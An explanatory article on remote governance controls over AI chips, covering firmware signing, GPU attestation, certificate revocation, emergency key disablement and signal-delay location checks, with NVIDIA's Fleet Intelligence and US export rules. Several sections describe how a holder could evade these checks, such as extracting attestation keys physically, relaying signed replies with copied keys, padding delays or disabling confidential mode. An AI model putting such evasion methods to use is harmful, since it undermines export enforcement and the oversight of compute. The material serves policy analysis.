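# Remote governance controls over AI chips and clusters, and the security risks they create

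## Who can control an AI chip after it is sold

Remote governance controls are technical means of monitoring, restricting or stopping an AI chip from a distance after its maker has sold it. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for AI calculations. Most of those in data centres are GPUs (graphics processing units), a type of chip first developed to render images. The buyer of a machine normally controls it, but the maker of a modern AI chip keeps a small part of that control, because the chip starts up only with low-level software that the maker has approved. Governments and researchers have proposed building on this so that an authority (a regulator, a treaty organisation, or a maker acting for one) could keep or regain some control over chips that others hold.

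Chips attract interest as a means of governing AI because they are easier to control than its other ingredients. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people can copy data, algorithms and trained models at will, whereas chips are physical objects from a supply chain in which a few firms dominate several key steps. Training a large model also takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, and uses a lot of power, which makes it hard to hide. The paper lists "hardware-based remote enforcement" as one of a dozen possible policy mechanisms. Its co-authors disagree about which of these would be desirable, and they warn that control over computing power could expose commercial secrets and concentrate power in the hands of whoever has that control.

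### Why authorities want a hold on chips

The most immediate reason to control chips after sale is diversion. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department could reliably tell who held the chips after export. In one smuggling case it cites, 2,400 chips went to a Malaysian shell company and sat in a local data centre to fool inspectors before they left for China. Some Chinese firms use chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes. Congress may soon require makers to track the location of their chips. Its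 leaders have cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Another reason for such controls is to support agreements between states. If two governments agreed to limit how large an AI model either side may train, each would want some way to check the other's clusters and perhaps to enforce the limit. CNAS lists compliance with future international agreements as one use of such mechanisms. The control would have to satisfy governments that distrust each other. If one American company held the only keys, the US government would be reassured but other governments would be alarmed.

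An authority might also want an emergency halt. If it believed an AI system was doing serious harm, or was about to, it would want the machines running that system to stop within minutes or hours, even if their holder had broken no rule and the chips were where they should be. Supporters of other remote controls do not necessarily support this one. CNAS favours research into chips that need a periodic licence to operate, but says it does not advocate remote shutdown at will.

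A design that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. An investigator tracing diverted chips can take weeks, but has to deal with people who lie about where the chips are. In an emergency halt, the holder of the chips may be honest, but there may be no time to investigate.

### The hardware and the parties

A US chipmaker might sell 10,000 AI chips to a cloud company in a third country, meaning one that is neither the United States nor a target of US export controls. The cloud company then rents all of them to an AI developer, which uses them to train a model. A cloud company like this one, which mainly rents out AI computing power, is called a "neocloud".

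Each accelerator sits in a server and depends on it for a general-purpose processor (CPU), memory, electricity and a network connection. With eight accelerators per server, a common layout, the order fills 1,250 servers. NVIDIA's newer rack-sized systems replace the server with a "compute tray", which in NVIDIA's documentation combines CPUs, GPUs and networking devices. Separate "switch trays" connect the GPUs to one another. A data-centre server usually also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators power, update and reset the machine remotely. Servers that work together as a single system form a cluster.

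Several parties have some control over this cluster. The maker designed the chips and keeps the secret keys it uses to approve their software. The cloud company owns the hardware and has the administrators' passwords. A data-centre operator, which may be the cloud company or a landlord, runs the building, including its power, cooling and locks. The AI developer rents the machines and decides what they compute, though it may never see them.

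The owner of an AI chip cannot always see what it is doing. NVIDIA's recent GPUs offer confidential computing, which keeps a tenant's data and code in a protected area while the chip works on them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes the system's owners and operators among those whom this protection should keep out. A cloud company can therefore own and house the chips but be unable to read the model that its tenant is training on them.

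The host government and the US government also have some control. The host government can use its police, inspectors and courts against the operator of the data centre. The US government has jurisdiction over the chip's maker, and it claims some authority over what happens abroad through export law. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 requires licences for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of AI computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. The rule may also cover chips already installed, since an operator can need a licence when it starts using them for such a customer, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The rule places a legal duty on the operator but does not technically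 prevent the chip from being used for a forbidden customer.

### Signatures, certificates and the root of trust

Almost every technical control over a chip depends on digital signatures. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the method. The signer makes signatures with a secret private key, and anyone can check them with a mathematically related public key. In most schemes, the signer first runs the message through a hash function, which condenses it to a short fixed-length number called a digest, and then signs the digest. In practice, any change to the message changes the digest, so the old signature fails the check.

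In a simplified example, the maker of the 10,000 accelerators wants to update their firmware, the software stored on a device that starts it and runs its basic functions. The maker signs the update with RSA, one of the signature methods in the standard, using numbers far too small for real use. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7, used with the same 33.

1. The maker condenses the update to a digest, say 5. It raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. That is the signature.
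2. The cloud company downloads the update together with the signature and loads both onto a server.
3. The chip raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5. It also computes the digest of the update that it has received. If that is 5 too, the chip runs the update.
4. If somebody has changed the update on the way, so that its digest is now 6, the signature still gives 5. The two numbers disagree and the chip refuses.

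Anybody could work out the private key for a modulus of 33 in a minute. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits, which makes the calculation infeasible, and in real signing schemes the digest is also padded before it is signed.

The check does not establish who owns the key. An attacker can make a key pair, sign a malicious update with it and supply the matching public key, and the update will pass the check. NIST gives the example of someone who signs a message with any working key pair and claims to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, a statement that ties a public key to its owner and is signed by a trusted party, the certification authority. Checking that signature requires the authority's own public key, which may have a certificate from another party. The chain of certificates has to end in a key that the checker trusts without further proof.

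A chip's root of trust is a part fixed at manufacture on which all later checks rest. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how this works in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. When the power comes on, a small security processor inside the GPU starts independently of the server's CPU, running code from read-only memory that nobody can change. The open-source driver sends it the location of a piece of firmware, along with a digest, a public key and a signature. The security processor starts this firmware only after verifying the signature, and the firmware then verifies and starts the GPU's main firmware.

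The public key used to verify the firmware arrives in the same message as the firmware, just as an attacker's key would, so the protection depends on a fixed reference inside the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the root of trust is on the chip itself and is used to check both the GPU's identity and its firmware. They add that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and that hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. NVIDIA built up these protections over several generations, and says that firmware authentication began with its Volta chips and the on-chip root of trust with Hopper.

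A device can also sign reports about itself, using its own private key. In NVIDIA's documentation for its switch systems, only the reporting component has access to its private key, and the company supplies a chain of certificates leading back to an NVIDIA certification authority. A thief who steals one device's key can impersonate that device, but a thief who steals the maker's firmware signing key can produce software that every chip trusting that key will accept. In the example, that means all 10,000 accelerators and any sister chips elsewhere.

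CNAS acknowledges that commercial mechanisms of this sort generally do not aim to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. A smuggler or a hostile state is such an attacker.

### Four remote powers

"Control" over a chip can mean four different things.

- To observe a chip is to learn something about it from outside, such as whether it is genuine, where it is or which firmware it runs.
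- To withhold is to refuse something that the chip or its user needs, such as an update, a certificate, a repair or the next shipment.
- To alter is to change the software or settings with which the chip runs.
- To stop is to make the chip cease working.

Proposals often conflate different kinds of control, as if an authority that could find a chip could also switch it off. Observation is the most developed kind. NVIDIA runs services that check cryptographically whether a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware. At the end of November 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool with which customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. But the company has disclosed no specific enforcement procedures or penalties for those who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes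 with new strict guidelines attached*. If 2,000 of 10,000 accelerators stopped reporting one night, the maker would know that something was wrong but would have no evident means of acting on the missing chips.

The chip maker could refuse to do further business with the cloud company, and such refusals can be drastic. NVIDIA has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Chips already in those countries keep running, because a refusal affects an installed chip only if the chip depends on what is withheld. If the maker stops issuing firmware, an ordinary GPU still starts on the old version, whose signature remains valid. A chip that needed an operating licence, a signed and limited permission to run, would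 stop working once the licence ran out and the maker refused to issue another.

The manufacturer of an AI chip usually authenticates a firmware update, and the chip's owner authorises its installation, as TechTarget explains. The manufacturer could therefore sign firmware that halves the chip's speed, but a cloud company that owns the chip could refuse to install it, though it could not write its own update. The manufacturer has some leverage, because it can bundle an unwelcome restriction with a security fix that the owner badly wants. Some settings can be changed without new firmware. The Linux kernel documentation describes an interface for reading and changing settings that include the confidential computing mode and the links between GPUs.

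A party that can sign new firmware and get it onto the server has not yet stopped the chips, because the firmware already loaded stays in place until a reset. Stopping the chips requires none of the other powers. The data-centre operator can cut the electricity to all 1,250 servers without holding any keys or knowing what the machines were calculating. The chips stay off only while the power is off, and they will start again if moved to another building.

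In the example, and with no special governance feature on the chips, the powers lie roughly like this:

| Party | Observe | Withhold | Alter | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | What the cloud company's tools report | Updates, repairs, future orders | Can sign firmware but not force its installation | No |
| Cloud company | Location, condition and power use; less of the tenant's work under confidential computing | The tenant's access | Can install signed firmware and change settings | Yes |
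| Data-centre operator, if separate | Power draw, and who enters the building | Electricity, cooling, entry | No | Yes, by cutting the power |
| AI developer | Its own jobs, and signed reports from the chips | Rent | Its own programs | Its own jobs |
| US government | What the maker and the cloud company disclose | Export licences | Only through the maker | No |
| Host government | What inspectors find | Permits | No | By court order or seizure |

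Neither NVIDIA nor the US government can stop the chips directly. NVIDIA says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The government could try to order NVIDIA to sign firmware that disables the chips, but the cloud company would still have to install it and restart its servers. A willing cloud company could turn the machines off when asked. An authority would need remote control if the company refused, or if the chips had already left the company's building.

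## Device certificates and remote attestation

An authority that wants to act on particular chips must be able to identify them. Serial numbers are weak evidence at a distance because anyone can copy them, so remote attestation uses cryptography. The chip produces a signed report of its identity and firmware, and a verifier, which may be a program or an online service, checks the report to determine whether the chip should be trusted.

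NVIDIA built attestation for confidential computing, so that a tenant could verify that a rented GPU was genuine before sending it secret data. The tenant wants this check to happen, but a regulator tracing diverted chips would need proof from their holder, and a holder with something to hide can decline to run the check.

### Checking a GPU step by step

NVIDIA has not published a full specification of its system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100, a GPU of the Hopper generation, and comparing the results with patents. The verifier they describe runs inside the tenant's confidential virtual machine, a protected partition of the server whose memory the owner cannot read. It works in this order:

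1. **Certificates.** The verifier collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver (the software through which the server uses the GPU). It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, since an attacker who had tampered with the driver could supply a false root. Then it checks the signatures along the chain.
2. **Revocation.** It asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
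3. **Challenge.** It sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, and requests a report.
4. **Report.** The GPU returns a report signed with its attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with the digest of a component such as a piece of firmware. Engineers call these digests measurements.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct digests for those versions (the reference values) and compares the two sets.
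6. **Verdict.** A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the verifier reports success and the user can choose to mark the GPU as ready.

The nonce prevents a smuggler from reusing an old report. If the smuggler saves a valid report from one of the 10,000 accelerators and sends it whenever a verifier asks, the check fails. The saved report contains an old nonce, say 4417, but the verifier has just sent 9052. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* specifies a 32-byte nonce, which allows about 10<sup>77</sup> values, so a repeat is extremely unlikely.

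NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything in an attestation verdict, including the hardware model, a device identifier, the firmware and driver versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are switched on. The list does not include the chip's location, owner or workload, which a regulator might want to know. A GPU would get the same favourable verdict before and after a smuggler moved it abroad, so a location check needs a separate technique.

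A GPU with flawed firmware can also pass attestation, as long as the firmware is exactly what NVIDIA shipped. Gu and colleagues found such a flaw in the H100, where the channel carrying commands from the driver encrypts the commands themselves but leaves most of the information about them readable. Someone who controls the server could follow the commands' progress, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

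### The standards behind the exchange

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages one component uses to request another's certificates and measurements. According to NVIDIA (2025), it is typically used between devices in servers and network equipment. The two components can also use it to agree on secret keys for encrypting their later traffic. In the H100, the driver sends the requests and a processor inside the GPU responds.

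The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, sets out how a device derives its keys. When the device starts, it computes its reporting key from a permanent secret and a digest of the firmware it is about to run. In a toy version, the secret is 12 and the digest is 5. The device multiplies them, divides by 17 and keeps the remainder, 9, as its key. If somebody changes the firmware so that its digest is 6, the key becomes 4. Real devices use functions that nobody can reverse to find the secret.

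Altered firmware therefore cannot sign with the genuine version's key. If a faulty firmware version leaks its key, the corrected version gets a new one, so the leaked key cannot be used to sign the corrected version's reports.

Gu and colleagues describe how the H100 derives its attestation key by mixing a secret fused into the silicon with firmware measurements. NVIDIA documents DICE by name for BlueField-3, a processor for network traffic. According to *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, NVIDIA installs one device-specific certificate during production, and the processor creates two more each time it boots. One contains a digest of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a digest of the firmware that runs afterwards.

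If an input to a key derived in this way changes, the device's key pair changes too and no longer matches the old certificate. This makes the certificate useless without any announcement from its issuer. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared specifications for data-centre hardware, calls this "certificate deactivation".

### From NVIDIA's root to a single device

The H100's certificate chain runs from NVIDIA's root through the GPU model and a "provisioner" to the individual device. NVIDIA (2026) is more specific about its switch trays, for which the factory holds the key at the level above the device.

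| Level | H100 GPU, after Gu and colleagues | Switch tray, after NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVIDIA root | NVIDIA identity root |
| 2 | GPU model | Authority for the tray's security chips, kept at NVIDIA's headquarters |
| 3 | Provisioner, which certifies individual GPUs | Manufacturing facility |
| 4 | Device identity key, fused into the GPU | Attestation key, held in the tray's security chip |
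| 5 | Attestation key, derived from the fused secret and the firmware | None |

The hierarchy lets each factory certify the devices it makes without holding the root key. A thief who stole one factory's signing key could certify fake devices in that factory's name, but NVIDIA could revoke that factory's certificate without replacing its root.

NVIDIA's verifier rejects a GPU if NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the GPU's chain, so revoking a certificate higher in the chain affects more devices. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 accelerators have gone missing. If NVIDIA knows which GPUs they are, it can revoke those 2,000 device certificates. If it knows only that they came from a certain provisioner, it could revoke the provisioner's certificate, but the verifier would then also reject every GPU from that provisioner that belongs to an honest customer.

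Some devices can also hold certificates that NVIDIA did not issue. BlueField-3 has extra slots where customers can install their own certificate chains, so a cloud company, or a regulator with the company's help, could give these processors a second identity. The certificates on NVIDIA's external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that accompany some of its products, however, lead to an NVIDIA root. NVIDIA does not support third-party alternatives (NVIDIA, 2026).

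### What revocation does

An issuer can revoke a certificate before it expires to signal that verifiers should no longer trust it. NVIDIA publishes revocations through an Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) server. A verifier sends the server a certificate's identifier and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day. The verifier can add a nonce to this request too, so that an attacker cannot replay an earlier "good" answer after NVIDIA has revoked the certificate.

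NVIDIA can also place a certificate on hold, which is technically a form of revocation but one that the issuer can later lift under the general rules for certificates. While the certificate is on hold, the attestation verdict carries a warning. For an ordinary revocation, NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide lists a failed check and recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it. This is sensible advice for a bank that may have rented a compromised GPU, but a smuggler can ignore it.

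NVIDIA can also revoke approval for software. Reference values have their own chain of certificates, and if NVIDIA revokes one, the affected driver or firmware version is no longer usable and the user should switch to another, according to the guide. A single revocation makes the check fail for every GPU on that version, whoever owns it, until the owner installs a version that NVIDIA still approves.

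NVIDIA's published description of these checks doesn't mention any response by the chip itself to a revocation. The verifier looks up the certificate on NVIDIA's server without involving the GPU. The documented system does have something like a lock, a "ready-state" that records whether the machine has passed attestation. In an operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) warns users not to set it to zero after attestation, because the driver will then fail to load until they reset the entire virtual machine. But the driver sets this state inside the tenant's own virtual machine, and the guide doesn't describe any way for NVIDIA to change it from outside or any link to the list of revoked certificates.

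A holder can also avoid the check by not using confidential computing. When Gu and colleagues ran their H100 with confidential mode off, the server's administrators could freely read and change the GPU's memory and control registers. Even if NVIDIA revoked the certificates of the 2,000 missing chips, the new holder could still train a model by leaving the mode off.

According to the background section of *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the session keys that protect its traffic with the processor only after the attestation chain validates. If so, a failed check would prevent confidential work on the chip. Gu and colleagues reconstructed a different sequence, in which the driver and the GPU agree on their keys while the GPU is starting, before the verifier requests any certificates. Because it rests on intercepted messages,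 their account is the better evidence for the H100, but Blackwell is a later generation and may behave differently. Even if the keys do depend on attestation, a GPU outside confidential mode does not need them.

A GPU could still react to the revocation of its certificate in some undocumented way, since outsiders can't inspect much of its firmware. But NVIDIA denies that its chips have kill switches, and a chip cut off from the network would have no obvious way to receive notice of the revocation.

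### Withholding the keys to a model

Revocation matters when the holder of a chip needs someone else's trust. The clearest case is when the owner of a valuable AI model sends it to another company's machines. The owner encrypts the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and gives the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. A machine that fails cannot decrypt the weights.

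NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, or recommended design, for this, which it last updated in June 2026. It involves three main parties: a model provider that owns the weights and controls their keys, a company that wants to use the model on its confidential data, and a platform operator that runs the machines but should see neither the weights nor the data.

A set of programs called Trustee, from the open-source project Confidential Containers, controls the release of keys. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to the system, describes three services. One stores the reference values, another compares the machine's evidence with them, and the third, the key broker, releases a key to a machine that requests it if the provider's policy allows. By default, Trustee refuses any request without valid evidence from protected hardware.

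Because the policy depends on measurements, an ordinary update can stop a model from starting. If the operator installs a new driver on all 1,250 servers, their measurements no longer match the registered values. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* therefore requires new reference values before the broker releases production keys again. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the operator to replace a failed virtual machine in an emergency, but does not give the operator access to unencrypted keys. If the repair changes a measured component, the broker also withholds the keys until somebody has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement.

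#### Emergency disablement

"Emergency disablement" is the closest feature to a remote stop in the NVIDIA design. It halts the release of keys for approved or suspect workloads. The appendix requires a record of who disabled key release, why, what this affected and how recovery is to be approved.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* states that after a model provider disables a key, decryption should fail while the machine is booting or the service is starting, and that the service "does not run with stale access". The test does not specify what happens to a model that is already running, with its weights decrypted in the GPU's memory.

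Suppose the AI developer in the example has finished training and offers its model to customers on 100 of the cloud company's servers, which hold 800 accelerators in total. At noon the developer learns that someone is using the model to help attack a power grid, and disables the key.

- At one o'clock, ten servers restart after a fault. They request the key, the broker refuses, and the model does not come back on those ten.
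- The other 90 servers have no reason to request the key again. Unless the developer has added some mechanism to recheck them, they go on running the model.
- To finish the job, somebody has to restart the 90 servers or end the service on them. The cloud company can do this in minutes if it cooperates.
- All 800 accelerators still work. The cloud company can rent them to another customer the same afternoon.

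Emergency disablement can therefore reliably stop a model from starting again, but it works poorly on one that is already running. It also controls only the model, not the chip, so anyone with their own unencrypted weights can run them on the chip without a key. To use this power, a government would have to direct the model provider or get the provider to write a requirement for government consent into its key-release policy.

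An intruder who gained the authority to disable keys could stop a model from starting on any machine that depended on the broker, without touching the chips. An intruder who could change the policy or the reference values could have the keys sent to a machine that had been tampered with, where the weights could be copied. NVIDIA's design calls for tests after each change to the verifier or the key broker, with evidence that should pass and evidence that should fail. The records of who disabled what would help investigators afterwards, but would not stop an intruder using a real administrator's account.

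#### Network access and support

An authority can apply the same method to other things a holder needs. A cluster's operator could require servers to pass attestation before they join its internal network. A GPU with a revoked certificate could still calculate on its own, but could not join thousands of others in training a large model. NVIDIA could also refuse repairs or technical support for a device that fails the check. These refusals work against a tenant or an honest owner. A smuggler who has acquired complete servers and network switches can connect them without requiring attestation, and probably already does without NVIDIA's support.

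### Dependence on NVIDIA's services

Checking an NVIDIA GPU requires NVIDIA's cooperation during the check as well as at the factory. NVIDIA runs three online services, which issue verdicts, supply reference values and report revocations. Using another company's verifier does not remove this dependence. Intel Trust Authority, for example, checks Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs together (Intel, 2026). Intel examines the processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no verdict on either chip.

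Intel's customers can also install a local verifier, a program that checks the GPU's evidence without sending it to NVIDIA for verification. It still needs reference values and the certificates' revocation status from NVIDIA. An operator can store the reference values for a driver version and reuse them, at least until the certificates behind them expire. A stored revocation response goes out of date quickly, after one day in NVIDIA's sample. A local verifier can therefore keep working through a brief outage of NVIDIA's verification service, but not through a long loss of contact with NVIDIA, unless its operator skips the revocation check.

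Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so checking the 10,000 accelerators once takes 1,250 requests. Intel advises production users to supply an access key for NVIDIA's service, because without one NVIDIA does not guarantee availability and may limit the number of requests. NVIDIA also requires a commercial licence from anyone who builds its attestation services into a paid product.

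This dependence lets NVIDIA, and any government that can give it orders, withhold the data that attestation needs. In the reference architecture, attestation fails before any key is released if reference values or revocation data are missing. An outage of the key broker also makes the workload fail closed, meaning that it stops because a required check cannot be completed. If NVIDIA refused to serve a country, models protected this way would fail to start there once the stored answers ran out, while unprotected models would keep working.

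An attacker could cause the same disruption by taking the services offline. Designers could make the system fail open, so that a model starts even when it cannot reach NVIDIA, but then a chip's holder could avoid the revocation check by blocking the connection. A foreign government may object to either choice, because both let an American company decide which chips count as trustworthy.

### Physical access to the keys

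All of these checks assume that only the device can use its private key. NVIDIA fuses this key into its GPUs during manufacture, and says that on Blackwell chips the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. This protects the key from a hacker who breaks into the server over a network, but gives weaker assurance against someone with physical access to the server.

Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys from the processors. An attacker with such a key can sign a report describing a protected virtual machine that does not exist, and because the signature is valid, the verifier cannot tell that the report is false. A model owner who trusts the report may then send the attacker the model's decryption key. Revoking the attestation key helps only after somebody has noticed the theft.

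The damage extends to the GPU even if the GPU's own key is safe. Intel explains that trust in a confidential GPU depends on the server's main processor, which sets up the connection and manages the data that passes through it. Gu and colleagues likewise conclude that compromising the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. So even when a report includes a genuine GPU, the data sent to that GPU may not be safe.

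Intel and AMD, the main makers of these processors, have replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. The protections on NVIDIA's GPUs have a similar limit. Gu and colleagues exclude attackers who open the chip's packaging to probe its internal connections, which is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. A cloud tenant may find this limit acceptable, since a reputable data centre has guards and cameras, and its owner would risk losing business. But a smuggler or a hostile state may be willing to destroy some of the hardware, and needs to succeed with only one device to obtain a key that verifiers will accept until its issuer revokes it.

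## Location checks and fleet monitoring

Attestation can prove that a GPU is genuine without showing where it is, so a regulator tracing diverted chips needs other evidence. The regulator can time how quickly a chip responds to a server at a known location, or rely on software that the cloud company installs to report on its chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that regulators could use location data to direct investigations and find missing chips. If future chips could enforce rules themselves, regulators could also remotely lock or slow those in forbidden places. The paper adds that location verification must work even when chip holders have strong reasons to lie.

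### Locating a chip by signal delay

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS works badly for checking a chip's location, because its signals are too weak to pass through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. The article describes a method that measures signal delay instead. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a message. The chip replies with proof of its identity, signed with its own key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server.

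Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds, a signal can therefore cover at most 2,000 km there and back, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. In general:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio or laser links through the air, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond.

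| Round trip | Greatest distance over fibre | Greatest distance through air |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km |

The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If signing takes 20 milliseconds, the distance limit over fibre grows by 2,000 km. The verifier can subtract those 20 milliseconds only if it knows that the chip cannot sign any faster.

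Suppose the 10,000 accelerators in the example went to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the verifier has a landmark server in the same city. A chip still there might reply in 2 milliseconds, not counting the time it takes to sign the reply. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 km away, so a chip moved there would need at least 25 milliseconds over fibre, or about 17 through the air. If the verifier requires a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip in Shenzhen would fail the check.

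The chip's holder can delay its reply but cannot speed it up. If the cloud company in Kuala Lumpur added 23 milliseconds to the reply from a chip that really was there, the verifier would know only that the chip was within 2,500 km, an area that reaches Shenzhen. The delay makes the chip look farther away and raises suspicion, so it would not help a smuggler make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur.

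Adding delay can help a smuggler if the verifier treats response time as a measure of actual distance and has no server near the approved site. Tokyo is about 2,900 km from Shenzhen and 5,300 km from Kuala Lumpur. If the only server is in Tokyo, a smuggler could delay each reply from a chip in Shenzhen by 24 milliseconds to make it appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. A server in Kuala Lumpur would prevent this, because replies from Shenzhen would take too long to pass as local.

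Landmark servers near a border need a stricter time limit. The Chinese city of Nanning is only about 330 km from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi would need an answer within about 3 milliseconds to rule out Nanning as the chip's location. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with NVIDIA's H100 chips used rented Google servers, so some of the equipment may already exist.

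Ordinary network congestion can also make a nearby chip look distant. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to prove that the chip is near. An attacker who slowed the data centre's whole network could still make thousands of correctly located chips fail the test at once. The chips would keep working, but investigators would have thousands of false alarms to deal with.

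The method depends on the chip's identity key staying inside the chip. If a smuggler leaves a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to pass the server's messages on to a GPU in Shenzhen, the relay fails because each message has to travel to Shenzhen and back, which takes too long. But if the smuggler has copied the GPU's key, the small computer can sign the reply itself in a millisecond or two. The server then accepts the signature and records the GPU at the approved address, wherever the GPU actually is.

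A smuggler would have to do this for every missing chip, because each has its own key. Hiding 2,000 GPUs from a verifier that checks each one would take 2,000 keys, whereas a single stolen key may be enough to trick a model owner into releasing a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a paper in favour of the bill discussed below, concedes that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But it considers them a strong and cheap deterrent, especially for large data centres, where smugglers would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That is plausible if smugglers have to attack each chip physically, but a flaw that let them extract keys through software would make copying the keys much easier.

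### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has built a version of the delay check. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that the company had developed optional software to indicate which country a chip was in. The software measured delays in communication with NVIDIA's servers and was about as accurate as other internet-based location services. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the software relied on the GPUs' confidential computing functions and would come first to Blackwell chips, and that NVIDIA was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

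The product that followed, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA presents it mainly as a maintenance tool and offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. The customer installs an agent, a small background program, on each server. The agent sends data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and the customer views the results on a dashboard.

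The agent collects data on the server, the GPUs, the links between them and the network. The data include:

- power use, temperature and signs of overheating;
- how busy each GPU and its memory are;
- hardware errors that may precede a failure;
- driver and firmware versions.

NVIDIA says the agent is "read-only", meaning it does not change the server's configuration, and that it collects only machine data. The company has published the agent's source code, and customers can write a sample of its output to their own disk to see what it sends. Customers can therefore check these claims about the agent, but not what NVIDIA's cloud service does with the data.

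The agent also runs an attestation check on each GPU once a day or on request. Fleet Intelligence supports this on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on Hopper. It can still monitor Hopper chips such as the H100, but its record of them depends on what the server's software reports. That is a serious gap for export enforcement, since smugglers have traded H100s openly in Shenzhen.

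The product groups servers by physical or cloud location, according to NVIDIA's technical description, which does not mention signal delay. When NVIDIA later made the tool compulsory for some customers, it did not specify how it would verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The method matters because a holder could modify an open-source agent to report a false address. The holder could not forge a GPU's signature without the key, so a location claim is much stronger if the GPU itself signs the timed reply.

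#### From an option to a requirement

NVIDIA first made Fleet Intelligence mandatory for new partners in Southeast Asia. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies there had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, which gives them preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that the tool remained voluntary for everyone else, and that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer using it.

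On 30 November, NVIDIA extended the requirement to some neoclouds elsewhere outside the United States. The company also said it would inspect customers' sites after delivery and that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA gave no starting date.

The suspected smuggling is larger than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. These figures are in H100-equivalents, so they are not exactly comparable with NVIDIA's count of GPUs. The number of GPUs enrolled is also a poor guide to how many smuggled chips the tool would catch, because honest customers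 are the most likely to enrol.

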